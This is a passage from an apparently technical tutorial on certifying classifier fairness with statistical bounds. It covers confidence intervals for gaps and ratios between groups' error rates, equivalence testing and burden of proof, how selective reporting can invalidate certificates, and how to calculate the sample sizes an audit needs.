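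With more than two groups, the auditor usually wants to bound the largest gap between any two. For K groups, the usual method gives each group a two-sided interval with failure probability δ/K and subtracts the smallest lower limit from the largest upper limit. Both limits may come from one small group because its interval is so wide. The auditor can then use the largest difference between one group's upper limit and a different group's lower limit, since a group has no gap with itself.

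Under this recipe, every additional group makes all the intervals wider. With 10 groups and δ = 0.05, each interval needs 99.5% confidence.

### Why the number of groups need not enter

The widening is unnecessary for a bound on the largest gap. Let h be the group with the highest population rate and l the group with the lowest, so that the largest gap is r_h − r_l. For every group, the auditor computes an upper limit that is too low with probability at most δ/2, and a lower limit that is too high with probability at most δ/2. The certified bound is

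B = the largest value of U_g − L_g′ over all pairs of different groups g and g′

One of those pairs is h and l, so B is at least U_h − L_l. If the bound fails, then r_h − r_l is greater than B and therefore greater than U_h − L_l. This can happen only if r_h is above U_h or r_l is below L_l. Each event has probability at most δ/2, so the bound fails with probability at most δ for any number of groups.

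The proof doesn't require the auditor to know which groups are h and l, and the auditor doesn't know. The population determines them before anyone draws a sample, so only two particular limits can cause the bound to fail. The groups with the highest and lowest estimates may well not be h and l. Choosing the extreme estimates tends to exaggerate the gap, but overestimating the gap doesn't invalidate an upper bound.

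The argument helps even with two groups. The usual method allows a 1.25% failure probability at each end of each interval, because it guards against failure at all four ends. Only two ends can cause the bound to fail, so each can be allowed 2.5%. Group B's upper limit then falls from 18.1% to 17.3%, and group A's lower limit rises from 8.0% to 8.2%. The certified bound falls from 10.1 to 9.1 points, which is within the tolerance.

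The improvement grows with the number of groups. Suppose the audit covers eight more groups, each with 110 false positives among 1,000 people. Groups A and B still determine the bound. The usual recipe with 10 intervals gives a bound of 12.3 points, while two one-sided limits at δ/2 still give 9.1.

Adding groups can still raise the bound, because the highest of many upper limits tends to be higher than the highest of two. If 10 groups of 200 people all had a population rate of 12%, chance would typically spread their estimates over about 7 points, and the certified bound would be around 16 points even though the true gap is zero. The bound is this high because there are many groups with small samples, and the usual correction for multiple claims would raise it further.

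The same reasoning applies to equalized odds when the auditor bounds the larger of the two gaps. Whichever gap is truly larger, only two limits can make the bound fail, so the bound in the COMPAS example falls from 27.1 to 25.9 points. A bound on the sum of the two gaps depends on four limits, so each must have a failure probability of δ/4.

This is an intersection–union test, which Roger Berger applied in 1982 to deciding whether a product meets several quality standards at once. Each standard has its own test, which starts by assuming that the product fails that standard. The inspector accepts the product only if every test rejects its assumption. If each test wrongly passes a failing product with probability at most δ, so does the whole procedure, because a product that should be rejected fails at least one standard, and accepting it would require that standard's test to make a mistake.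 In a fairness audit, the standard for each ordered pair of groups is that the first group's rate exceeds the second's by no more than ε. The auditor can therefore use any valid test for each pair at the full level δ, without dividing δ by the number of pairs.

The problem of bounding the range of several means predates even Berger's paper. In *Upper Confidence and Fiducial Limits to the Range of Several Means*, Causey (1975) considered it for normally distributed data and found that limits derived from simultaneous confidence regions, which cover all the means at once, were "rather conservative".

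The saving applies only to an upper bound on the largest gap. An auditor who also reports an interval for every group, or names the pairs that differ, must split δ among those separate claims. An auditor who wants to show that a classifier is unfair needs a lower bound on the largest gap, which doesn't get the saving. That bound is the largest of many lower limits, and an error in any one of them can make it too high.

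### Bounding the difference directly

Instead of combining two intervals, the auditor can apply one inequality to the observed difference. The form of Hoeffding's inequality given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* covers a sum S of independent terms that may have different ranges. If term i always lies between a_i and b_i, then

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)²)

The difference between two estimated rates is a sum of this kind. In the running example, each of group B's 200 cases adds 1/200 if it is a false positive and nothing otherwise. Each of group A's 1,000 cases subtracts 1/1,000 or nothing. The squared ranges add up to 200/200² + 1,000/1,000², or 1/200 + 1/1,000. Allowing for errors in both directions and solving for t gives

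t = √(½ · (1/n_A + 1/n_B) · ln(2/δ))

For δ = 0.05, t is 10.5 points, so the bound on the gap is 12.5 points. Subtracting two separate Hoeffding intervals gives a bound of 17.1 points, because their half-widths, 4.7 and 10.5 points, add up to 15.1 before rounding. The direct bound is tighter because the two groups' contributions add under the square root, where the larger group's contribution is small.

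The auditor can use a one-sided bound here too. The gap is the higher true error rate minus the lower one, so an upper bound on it can fail only if the sample underestimates that difference by too much. Replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) reduces t to 9.5 points and the bound to 11.5.

Taufiq and colleagues propose another direct method. They pair each case in the smaller group with a randomly chosen case from the larger one and treat the differences within pairs as a single sample. This avoids the union bound, but they note that it can discard much of the data when one group is small. In the running example it would discard 800 of group A's 1,000 cases.

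Pairing also works badly with Hoeffding's inequality, which squares the range of the paired differences. Each difference can be −1, 0 or 1, so the range is 2. The half-width is 19.2 points, more than the 15.1 from two separate intervals. Applying the two-sample formula to the same 400 cases would give 13.6. Pairing is more useful with a method that uses the variance of the differences instead of their range.

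*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* does use the variance. Each labelled person counts positively or negatively depending on their group, and the method divides their cost by the group's share of the population. The average of these values is an estimate of the difference between the groups. Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes account of variance, then gives

P(|estimate − true difference| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−n t² / (2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)))

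Here n is the total number of people, σ² is the variance of the individual values, C is the largest possible cost and γ is a known lower bound on the smaller group's share. The bound γ is needed because a rare group's members get very large weights. If only one person in a thousand belonged to the group, a single error could count for 1,000.

In the running example, γ is one sixth if the sample matches the population. Using the sample's variance for σ² gives a half-width of 7.8 points and a bound of 9.8 points. But the inequality requires the population variance, so this bound has no finite-sample guarantee. In Ethayarajh's test on a dataset of sentence pairs divided by genre, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, even with 100 examples, which suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary.

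The paper's best-known figure looks too pessimistic for the same reason. It is for a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. According to the paper, showing this difference at 95% confidence would take at least 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest suitable dataset. The calculation uses the largest possible variance, which would occur only if the system got every sentence wrong. With the two-sample Hoeffding bound, 1,476 sentences of each kind are enough, or 2,952 in total, which is fewer than the 3,160 in WinoBias.

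The normal approximation gives the smallest bounds. Because the groups are independent samples, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, and the Wald half-width is

z · √(r̂_A(1 − r̂_A)/n_A + r̂_B(1 − r̂_B)/n_B)

The square root is 2.5 points. With z = 1.96, the half-width is 4.9 points and the bound on the gap is 6.9 points. Subtracting two 97.5% Wald intervals gives a bound of 9.3 points. A one-sided Wald bound, with z = 1.645, is 6.1 points.

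| Method | Guarantee | Certified bound | Within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two-sided intervals subtracted | finite-sample | 17.1 | no |
| Hoeffding, only the needed sides | finite-sample | 15.9 | no |
| Hoeffding on the difference, two-sided | finite-sample | 12.5 | no |
| Hoeffding on the difference, one-sided | finite-sample | 11.5 | no |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided intervals subtracted | finite-sample | 10.1 | no |
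| Bernstein on the difference, sample variance | asymptotic | 9.8 | yes |
| Clopper–Pearson, only the needed sides | finite-sample | 9.1 | yes |
| Wald on the difference, two-sided | asymptotic | 6.9 | yes |
| Wald on the difference, one-sided | asymptotic | 6.1 | yes |

Only one method in the table has a finite-sample guarantee and gives a bound within the tolerance. It combines separate intervals, which makes the bound looser than necessary, but it uses the binomial distribution. At these rates, using the binomial distribution matters more than treating the difference directly, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for far more variance than the data have. An auditor could in principle do both by testing every possible pair of rates against the observed counts. Statisticians have developed exact intervals of this type for the difference between two rates, but these take longer to compute.

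The auditor has to choose the method before seeing the counts, because one who computed all nine bounds and reported the smallest would in effect always be using the one-sided Wald bound.

### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

Many audits compare rates by dividing them. The best-known such standard is the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines on hiring issued in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule covers selection rates, but an auditor can compute the same ratio for any rate.

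Here a model is fair if the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is large enough, so the auditor needs a lower bound on it. The worst case is again at opposite ends of the intervals:

certified ratio = the smallest value of L_g / U_g′ over all pairs of different groups g and g′

The argument about the number of groups also applies here. This bound can fail only if the lower limit for the group with the lowest true rate is above that rate, or the upper limit for the group with the highest true rate is below that rate, so limits at δ/2 are enough.

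In the running example, the observed ratio is 10% divided by 12%, or 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. The certified ratio is 8.2% divided by 17.3%, or 0.47. So the limits that put the gap within 10 points also allow one group's false positive rate to be more than twice the other's.

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, work with the ratio directly. They use the delta method, which replaces a curved function of sample averages with its tangent line at the true values. In large samples the averages are close to those values, so the tangent is a good approximation and the estimated ratio is roughly normal. For two groups, its standard error comes to

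ratio · √((1 − r_A)/(n_A r_A) + (1 − r_B)/(n_B r_B))

Substituting the sample estimates for the rates gives 0.18 in the running example, so the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 1.18.

An interval that extends equally far on both sides of a ratio can give different answers from the same data, depending on which group's rate is the numerator. If the auditor divides group B's rate by group A's instead, the estimate is 1.20 and the interval runs from 0.70 to 1.70. Converting the upper limit of 1.70 back into a ratio of A to B gives a lower limit of 0.59, but the first calculation gave 0.48. Analysts often avoid this by computing the interval for the logarithm of the ratio, which gives a lower limit of 0.55 either way.

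Besse and colleagues computed ratios for several well-known datasets. In the German Credit data, the ratio of success rates between applicants of different origins was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87. Although 0.77 is below the 0.8 threshold, they conclude that the data do not establish a violation, since the interval extends above 0.8. Because the interval also includes values below 0.8, the data do not establish compliance either. For COMPAS, the interval ran from 0.68 to 0.74, entirely below the threshold.

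They also propose a test whose null hypothesis is that the ratio is at most a chosen threshold, such as 0.8. The test rejects this hypothesis only when the estimate is far enough above the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the classifier is fair, as a certificate requires. The German Credit data could not pass the test at 0.8 because the estimated ratio is below that threshold.

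### Ratios of small rates

Ratios become very uncertain when both rates are low. Suppose a classifier makes 5 false positives among 1,000 people in group A and 1 among 200 in group B. Both estimated rates are 0.5%, so the observed gap is 0 and the observed ratio is 1. With Clopper–Pearson limits at δ/2, the certified bound on the gap is 2.6 percentage points. The certified ratio is 0.01, so group A's true rate could still be about 90 times group B's. One more false positive in group B would halve the observed ratio but raise the observed gap by only half a percentage point.

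If one group has no false positives, the lower limit on its false positive rate is 0, and so is the certified ratio. A classifier that made no mistakes in either group could therefore never receive a certificate based on this ratio, however many people the auditor checked. With no false positives among the same 1,000 and 200 people, the certified bound on the gap would be 1.8 points.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. False positive rates of 1% and 2% have a ratio of 0.5, while the corresponding true negative rates, 99% and 98%, have a ratio of 0.99. The gap is 1 percentage point in both cases. An audit policy that uses ratios must therefore specify the outcome as well as the threshold.

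### When the two criteria disagree

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, argue that researchers should prefer ratios to differences unless the application gives a reason not to. They asked five teams that had published recent fairness papers why they had used differences, and all five said earlier work had done so.

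Their central result is simple algebra. If the shortfall is defined as 1 minus the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one, then

shortfall = gap / higher rate

The shortfall is the gap divided by the higher rate, which is at most 1, so the shortfall is never smaller than the gap. A model whose shortfall is at most 0.1 therefore has a gap of at most 10 points. A small gap doesn't guarantee a small shortfall, since rates of 1% and 2% have a gap of 1 point and a shortfall of 0.5.

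The difference between the two measures depends on how high the rates are. Yeh and colleagues show that if both rates lie between a and b, the shortfall lies between gap/b and gap/(a + gap). When both rates are between 1% and 10%, a gap of 5 points gives a shortfall between 0.50 and 0.83. When both are between 85% and 94%, the same gap gives a shortfall between 0.053 and 0.056, so the choice of measure hardly matters once the auditor adjusts the threshold.

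In practice, the two thresholds usually differ, and either criterion can be the stricter one. With a 10-point tolerance for the gap and a four-fifths rule for the ratio, rates of 1% and 2% pass the first and fail the second. Rates of 50% and 62% have a gap of 12 points and a ratio of 0.81, so they fail the first and pass the second.

Yeh and colleagues also drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models on each of two datasets, COMPAS and a collection of political statements labelled as true or false. When the models had no access to race or party, the gaps in error rates were mostly small, but the shortfalls still ranged from 0 to 1. They warn that a model may therefore satisfy a limit on the gap without any effort to make it fair. Some trained models showed the same effect. One training method that enforces a fairness limit with high confidence produced COMPAS models with small gaps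 in false negative rates but widely varying ratios.

This is a good reason to report both measures, as they recommend for anyone who uses the difference, but a weaker reason to base a certificate on the ratio. Yeh and colleagues leave open whether one approach needs less data than the other when training a fair model. For certification, their formula implies that the ratio needs more data when rates are low. A four-fifths rule allows a gap of 10 points if the higher rate is 50%, which a moderate sample can establish, but only 0.4 points if the higher rate is 2%, which requires much narrower intervals.

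## What a fairness certificate asserts

In the running example, the exact upper bound on the gap in false positive rates is 9.1 points, so the auditor can certify that the gap is within the tolerance of 10. If the bound had been 12 points, the auditor could not have issued a certificate. But with an observed gap of only 2 points, there would have been no grounds for calling the classifier unfair either. An audit therefore needs three possible verdicts:

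- Certify the classifier if the upper bound on the gap is at most ε.
- Report a violation if the lower bound on the gap is greater than ε.
- Otherwise, declare the data insufficient.

With two groups, the lower bound on the gap is the larger of L_B − U_A and L_A − U_B, or zero if both are negative. The saving for upper bounds does not apply here, so each of the four limits gets a failure probability of δ/4. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the 97.5% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the false positive rate have a lower limit of 42.2% for black defendants and an upper limit of 26.0% for white defendants. The lower bound on the gap is therefore about 16 points, and an auditor with a tolerance of 10 points would report a violation. In the running example, the lower bound is zero because the two groups' intervals overlap.

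A certificate is false only if the gap exceeds ε, and a violation report is false only if the gap is at most ε. Only one of these verdicts can be false for any given classifier, so the auditor can allow each bound a 5% failure probability and still have at most a 5% chance of a wrong verdict.

The certificate asserts that the gap is at most ε, and that a classifier with a larger gap had at most a 5% chance of receiving it. The share of certificates that are false can be much higher than 5%. Suppose auditors test 100 classifiers, of which 90 are outside the tolerance and 10 are within it. If each of the 90 has a 5% chance of passing and each of the 10 has a 50% chance, the auditors should expect 4.5 false certificates and 5 true ones.

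### The test behind the certificate

In the language of hypothesis testing, the auditor starts from a null hypothesis and gives it up only if the data would be improbable under it. For a certificate, the null hypothesis is that the classifier is unfair:

H₀: gap > ε  against  H₁: gap ≤ ε

Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amount as the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) set out the standard method. It splits the null hypothesis into two parts, one for each direction in which the difference could be too large, and tests each part at level δ. The drugs count as equivalent only if both parts are rejected.

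In the running example, the estimated difference between group B and group A is 2 points, with a standard error of 2.5. The first test checks whether the true difference could be −10 points or lower. The estimate is 12 points above that limit, or 4.8 standard errors. The second test checks whether the true difference could be 10 points or higher. The estimate is 8 points below that limit, or 3.2 standard errors. Both distances exceed the required 1.645 standard errors, so the classifier passes.

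Schuirmann notes that this procedure always gives the same answer as checking whether a 1 − 2δ confidence interval lies inside the tolerance. For δ = 5%, that means a 90% interval, which here runs from −2.1 to 6.1 points. A 90% interval is enough for the same reason that the certified bound needs only one-sided limits. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies the same procedure to comparisons between machine-learning models. It warns that the total error stays below the stated level only if each of the two tests stays within its own level, and tests based on approximate distributions do so only roughly. The auditor can avoid that problem by using Clopper–Pearson limits, but this makes the bound larger.

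Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) showed in *An unbiased test for the bioequivalence problem* that the two one-sided tests are overly strict in another way. When data are scarce, even a classifier with no gap can have less than a 5% chance of passing, although the rules allow an unfair classifier up to a 5% chance. They constructed tests that are more powerful in every case, but the simpler procedure is still the most common, according to *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*.

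### Certifying because no gap was found

Many audits start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the gap is zero. If the data do not contradict it, the auditor treats the classifier as fair.

Drug researchers once did much the same. They tested for a difference between two drugs and, if they found none, declared the drugs equivalent, provided that the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered. Schuirmann gives an example in which differences of up to 20 units are acceptable. A study that estimated the difference at 10 units with a standard error of 6 would pass, but one with the same estimate and a standard error of 2 would fail, because it is precise enough to show that the difference is not zero. Under the two one-sided tests, the first study fails and the second passes. The older method also did not control the risk of false approval, which could reach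 6% in small studies and 9.6% in larger ones, with the maximum approaching 20% as the sample size grows without limit.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, bring back the zero-gap hypothesis for fairness certificates. They measure each group's disparity as the difference between its average on some measure, such as its rate of positive predictions, and a reference value, such as the population average. They take this definition from John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, who issue certificates of a different kind for many groups at once.

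To test a proposed set of disparities d, the method gives each of the n people in the sample a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It chooses the weights so that the weighted data show exactly the disparities d, while keeping the product of the weights as large as possible. The product is largest when every weight is 1/n. The further d lies from what the sample shows, the more unequal the weights must be and the smaller their product. The test statistic is

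ℓ(d) = −2 ln(largest possible product / n^(−n))

If d is the true set of disparities for m groups, the statistic ℓ(d) follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom in large samples. The 95% confidence region contains every d for which ℓ(d) is below that distribution's 95th percentile. If the region includes the d in which every group's disparity is zero, the algorithm returns "Model fairness certified".

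The method computes confidence regions well. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data and no separate estimate of the variance. Tang and colleagues simulated squared prediction errors for 2, 5 and 10 groups, with 2,000 to 8,000 cases in total. Their 95% regions contained the true disparities in 93.7% to 95.5% of 2,000 repetitions. Cherian and Candès's bootstrap method, which repeatedly resamples the data, achieved 89.4% to 93.3%. With 10 groups and 4,000 cases, the bootstrap runs took 50 minutes, while a faster variant of the new method took about two seconds.

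These simulations measure how often the region contains the true values. For certificates, good coverage guarantees only that a model with zero disparity will receive one about 95% of the time. It does not limit how often an unfair model will receive one, which the simulations did not measure.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2 of 10 people in one group and 5 of 10 in another, an observed gap of 30 points. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to 70 points, so the data are compatible with a gap of 70. Because the interval also includes zero, an auditor who follows the zero-gap rule issues a certificate. Tang and colleagues' formula, with the pooled rate of 35% as the reference value, gives a p-value of 0.36, and the model would fail only if the p-value were below 0.05. Under the three-outcome rule, the upper bound is 79 points and the lower bound is zero, so the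 data are insufficient.

| False positives in the two groups | Observed gap | Approximate 95% interval for the difference | Zero-gap rule | Three-outcome rule, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 and 5 of 10 | 30 points | −10 to 70 | certificate | insufficient data (bound 79) |
| 100 of 1,000 and 24 of 200 | 2 points | −2.9 to 6.9 | certificate | certificate (bound 9.1) |
| 10,000 of 100,000 and 12,000 of 100,000 | 2 points | 1.7 to 2.3 | no certificate | certificate (bound 2.4) |
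| 349 of 1,488 and 805 of 1,795 (COMPAS) | 21 points | 18 to 25 | no certificate | violation |

Under the zero-gap rule, the classifier with a 30-point gap in a tiny sample passes, and the one that almost certainly has a gap of about 2 points fails. More data also makes the certificate harder to get for any classifier with a real gap. If the population rates were 20% and 50%, a classifier would get a certificate under Tang and colleagues' formula in more than 80% of samples with 10 people per group, about a quarter of samples with 50, and about 2% of samples with 100.

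Under the three-outcome rule, scarce data can instead prevent certification. With 10 people per group, no result could qualify for a certificate with a 10-point tolerance, because the bound would be 31 points even if the classifier produced no false positives in either group.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a group of only a few people may never provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the observed disparity. An auditor using the zero-gap rule would therefore always certify the model's treatment of such a group.

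The COMPAS analysis by Tang and colleagues shows how uncertainty helps a model pass. Among flagged defendants, the share who went on to reoffend was 3.8 points higher for black defendants than for white ones. The 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 5.8 points and excludes zero, so the model fails. But an interval this narrow reflects only the sampling error among the 2,174 flagged black defendants and treats the rate for white defendants, which comes from just 854 people, as exact. Including the error in that rate widens the interval to between about −0.03 and 7.7 points, which just includes zero, so the model would receive a certificate under the same rule.

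Researchers in related fields have explicitly ruled out this inference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model changes its accuracy, includes this advance commitment: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

### The burden of proof

The choice of null hypothesis determines who loses when the evidence is weak. Weak evidence favours the company that runs the classifier if the auditor presumes that the classifier is fair, and counts against the company if the auditor presumes that it is unfair.

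Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) make a reasonable case for presuming fairness in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, a follow-up to the empirical-likelihood paper. They argue that a false finding of a violation can be costly for the regulator and the organisation. They replace the zero-gap hypothesis with a tolerance and report a violation only if a lower confidence bound on the disparity exceeds it, which is the second verdict of the three-outcome rule. Otherwise, they conclude only that the evidence is not strong enough to report a violation. They no longer issue fairness certificates, and they now require the error in the reference value to be negligible.

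For early warnings, where missing a problem may be worse than a false alarm, Tang and colleagues offer more sensitive tests in the same paper. With the settings used in their simulations, the most sensitive test raises an alarm in about 12.6% of large samples when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance, instead of the usual 5%. They say that such an alarm is not a formal finding of a violation.

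American discrimination law also places the first burden on the accuser. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), plaintiffs usually have to provide statistical evidence that a practice harms one group more than another, and they often have less money, expertise and access to the system than the company they are challenging.

These are reasons not to accuse a company on weak evidence, but they don't justify giving it a certificate. The public will read a certificate as positive evidence of fairness, and an interval from −10 to 70 points doesn't provide that evidence.

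The company also usually controls the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses New York City's Local Law 144, which requires "statistically significant" bias audits of automated hiring tools but does not specify the null hypothesis. Employers have a reason to release as little data as possible if auditors presume that a tool complies, and enough to prove compliance if auditors presume that it does not. Also, because a test can reject its null hypothesis but cannot confirm it, an auditor who presumes compliance can never obtain a statistically significant finding that a tool complies.

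Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, place the burden of proof on the firm because it controls the system. Their audit uses the same three outcomes, which they call Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information. They point out that this approach also benefits a firm with a fair system. In a large dataset, a test for any difference will flag even trivial gaps, but an equivalence test lets the firm show that its gap is small enough.

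The drawback is that a fair classifier may fail to get a certificate because one group is small. This can be expensive for a small company, and a group with only a few hundred members cannot supply thousands of cases. With the third verdict, the auditor at least does not call such a classifier unfair. Huang and Hooker recommend following that verdict with more data collection or a procedure fixed in advance. An auditor can also reduce the risk by calculating the required sample size before the audit, which Singh and colleagues recommend doing to judge whether existing data are sufficient.

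A regulator can reasonably use both presumptions for different decisions. It can require strong evidence of a violation before imposing a fine, and strong evidence of compliance before granting a certificate. The three-outcome rule already does this, since it uses the lower bound for accusations and the upper bound for certificates.

### What invalidates a certificate

Huang and Hooker insist that the auditor set the tolerance before examining the data. Their own results show that the tolerance can decide whether a company passes. They analysed the car insurance prices that 34 Illinois companies quoted for one standard driver in different ZIP codes. After adjusting for risk, they estimated that Garrison, the company with the smallest gap, charged 9.1% more in areas where most residents belonged to minorities, with a 90% interval from 7.7% to 10.5%. Their audit required a gap of at most 5%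 of the average premium and a price ratio that satisfied a four-fifths rule. Garrison failed the first requirement, as did every other company, but it would have passed an audit that used only the four-fifths rule.

A confidence bound remains valid even if the auditor chooses the tolerance ε after seeing it, because a gap of at most 9.1 points is also at most 10 or 12. But the certificate no longer works as a standard, since an auditor who can raise ε to match the bound can certify any classifier, including one with a gap of 40 points. If nobody fixed a tolerance in advance, the auditor should publish the bound without a certificate, so that readers can compare it with their own standards. Choosing the error rate, the groups or the statistical method after seeing the results is worse, because it can make the bound itself wrong more often than stated.

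A fairness certificate can mislead if the developer tests many models and reports only one that passes. Suppose a developer tests 20 models on the same held-out data, and each has a gap just above the tolerance. Each may have a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer could then report only that model, with a certificate that looks the same as a valid one.

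If the developer fixed the list of models beforehand, the auditor can again divide the failure probability by the number of models and test each one at δ/20. Lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.25% raises the certified bound in the running example from 9.1 to about 13 points, so the classifier no longer passes.

A less demanding solution is to split the held-out data in two. The developer compares all 20 models on the first part, picks one, and tests only that model on the second part, using the full 5% error probability.

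The problem is harder when the developer changes the model after each failure and tries again. If the auditor says only "not certified" each time, using δ/20 for each attempt still works for up to 20 attempts. The developer learns nothing else from the held-out data, so the next model can't depend on why the earlier ones failed, and the sequence of models is in effect fixed in advance. If the auditor also says whether each failure was a violation or a lack of data, the developer has two possible next models after each failure, and the union bound has to cover about a million possible models over 20 attempts. If the auditor reveals the error rates, the developer can tailor the next model to the particular people in the sample.

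Using new data for each attempt prevents this tailoring, but a correction is still needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that errors accumulate over repeated audits even when each uses an independent sample, and that this is harder to control when nobody knows how many audits there will be. One solution is to give attempt j a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)). For δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts follow.

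The gap between groups' error rates is as unreliable on the training data as the error rates themselves, especially if the training method penalises the gap and so reduces it most on those data. Correcting for the number of models tested doesn't help much, since training in effect searches through an enormous number of them. The auditor needs held-out data that the developer hasn't used to set the decision threshold or to decide when to stop training. Some training methods set data aside at the start and return a model only if it passes a test on them.

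### Adding "collect data" and "monitor"

A company that receives a verdict of insufficient data still has to decide what to do next. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose a framework called Statistical Actionability that gives one of four recommendations: mitigate the disparity, collect more data, monitor the system or take no action.

The recommendation depends on the observed gap, the estimated probability that the true gap exceeds a chosen threshold, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. It also depends on the costs of acting and of waiting. The recommendation is to mitigate when the gap is large and the evidence is strong, to collect data when the gap may be important but the group is too small to tell, and to monitor when the signs of a problem are weaker.

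In simulations, Fan and Wang compared this framework with a rule based only on the observed gap. The framework reduced the share of false alarms from 37.4% to 3.7%, the share of missed bias from 16.1% to 4.8%, and the average decision cost by 19.2%, from 1.195 to 0.966. A rule based only on confidence intervals missed 44.8% of the bias and had a cost of 1.624, higher than the 1.505 for always mitigating.

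The cost figures are hard to interpret because the section that Fan and Wang cite for their cost function does not state the costs. Both error rates of the new framework are below 5%, yet its cost is 81% of the simple rule's, so most of that cost probably comes from collecting data and monitoring. The 19.2% saving would then depend heavily on the costs assigned to those two actions. The reported error rates are also puzzling, since a strategy that always mitigates should miss no bias, but its missed-bias rate is given as 0.46%.

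Fan and Wang then calibrated the framework's thresholds and tested it in five new simulated settings. In four of them, its cost was within 2% of the best achievable by their reference rule. In the fifth, where serious bias was rare, its cost was 54.5% above that reference, and the uncalibrated version did better. Fan and Wang attribute this to the calibrated version waiting too long for evidence.

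Fan and Wang also applied their framework to 38 audits of standard research datasets. The gap-only rule recommended mitigation in 32 of them, and the new framework in 8. In 20 cases, the recommendation changed from mitigation to collecting data. The new framework is more cautious, but these audits can't show whether it is more accurate, because nobody knows the right decision in them. Fan and Wang leave finite-sample guarantees to future work.

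The framework could still help an auditor decide what to do after an inconclusive result. But a "no action" recommendation means only that the evidence does not justify intervening. A company should not present it as a fairness certificate without a guaranteed upper bound on the gap.

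## How sample size determines the certified bound

When an audit ends without enough data to reach a decision, the company needs to know how many more labelled cases it would take. An auditor can calculate this before collecting any data by solving the interval and bound formulas for the sample size n. The answer depends mainly on how far the true gap is below the tolerance and how many usable cases come from the smaller group, and much less on the failure probability.

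### Cases needed for a given half-width

Hoeffding's interval for a single rate has a half-width of t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses this formula to calculate how many cases are needed to estimate the rate of biased labels in a disadvantaged group. For an estimate within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the paper gives 184 cases (strictly 185, since the formula gives 184.4). Because the half-width t is squared, halving it takes four times as many cases, and getting within 1 point takes about 18,400.

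The Clopper–Pearson interval needs fewer, but the number depends on the rate, which the auditor has to guess. Thulin derives a formula for the sample size at which the interval has an expected total length d. If r₀ is the guess and v = r₀(1 − r₀), then

n = [2z²v + 2z√(z²v² + dv) + d] / d²

For a guessed rate of 5% and a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide, the formula gives 331 cases, and an exact computation gives 329. Hoeffding's interval would need nearly 3,000. If the true rate is closer to 50% than the guess is, the sample will be too small. An auditor can rule that out by guessing 50%, but this raises the requirement to 1,577 cases. Thulin considers that guess needlessly cautious in most applications.

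### Cases needed for a certificate

A certificate requires the certified bound to be at most ε. The bound is the observed gap plus a margin for sampling error, so the slack, ε minus the true gap Δ, must cover both the margin and any amount by which the observed gap exceeds Δ by chance.

Let s be the standard error of the observed difference. Under the normal approximation, the one-sided margin is z_δ·s, where z_δ is 1.645 for δ = 5%. Let β be the chance that a classifier within tolerance misses its certificate, so that the power is 1 − β. With probability 1 − β, the observed gap exceeds the true one by at most z_β·s, where z_β is 0.842 for a power of 80%. The auditor therefore needs (z_δ + z_β)·s to be at most ε − Δ. With m cases in each group, s² is (σ_A² + σ_B²)/m, where σ² = r(1 − r) is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. Solving for m gives

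m = (z_δ + z_β)² (σ_A² + σ_B²) / (ε − Δ)²

If the true gap is close to zero, the estimate can be too far off in either direction, so β/2 should replace β. Singh and colleagues give a formula of the same form for detecting unfairness. Its denominator contains the amount by which the presumed gap exceeds the tolerance. They note that internal auditors may prefer to swap the hypotheses, which gives the version above.

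The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the slack, so cutting the slack from 10 points to 2 multiplies the sample by 25 if everything else stays the same. The table shows the number of cases needed in each group for 80% power when the tolerance is 10 points and group A's rate is 10%.

| True gap | Slack | Cases per group, δ = 5% | Cases per group, δ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
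| 2 points | 8 points | 190 | 360 |
| 5 points | 5 points | 540 | 1,020 |
| 8 points | 2 points | 3,700 | 6,900 |
| 9 points | 1 point | 15,100 | 28,500 |

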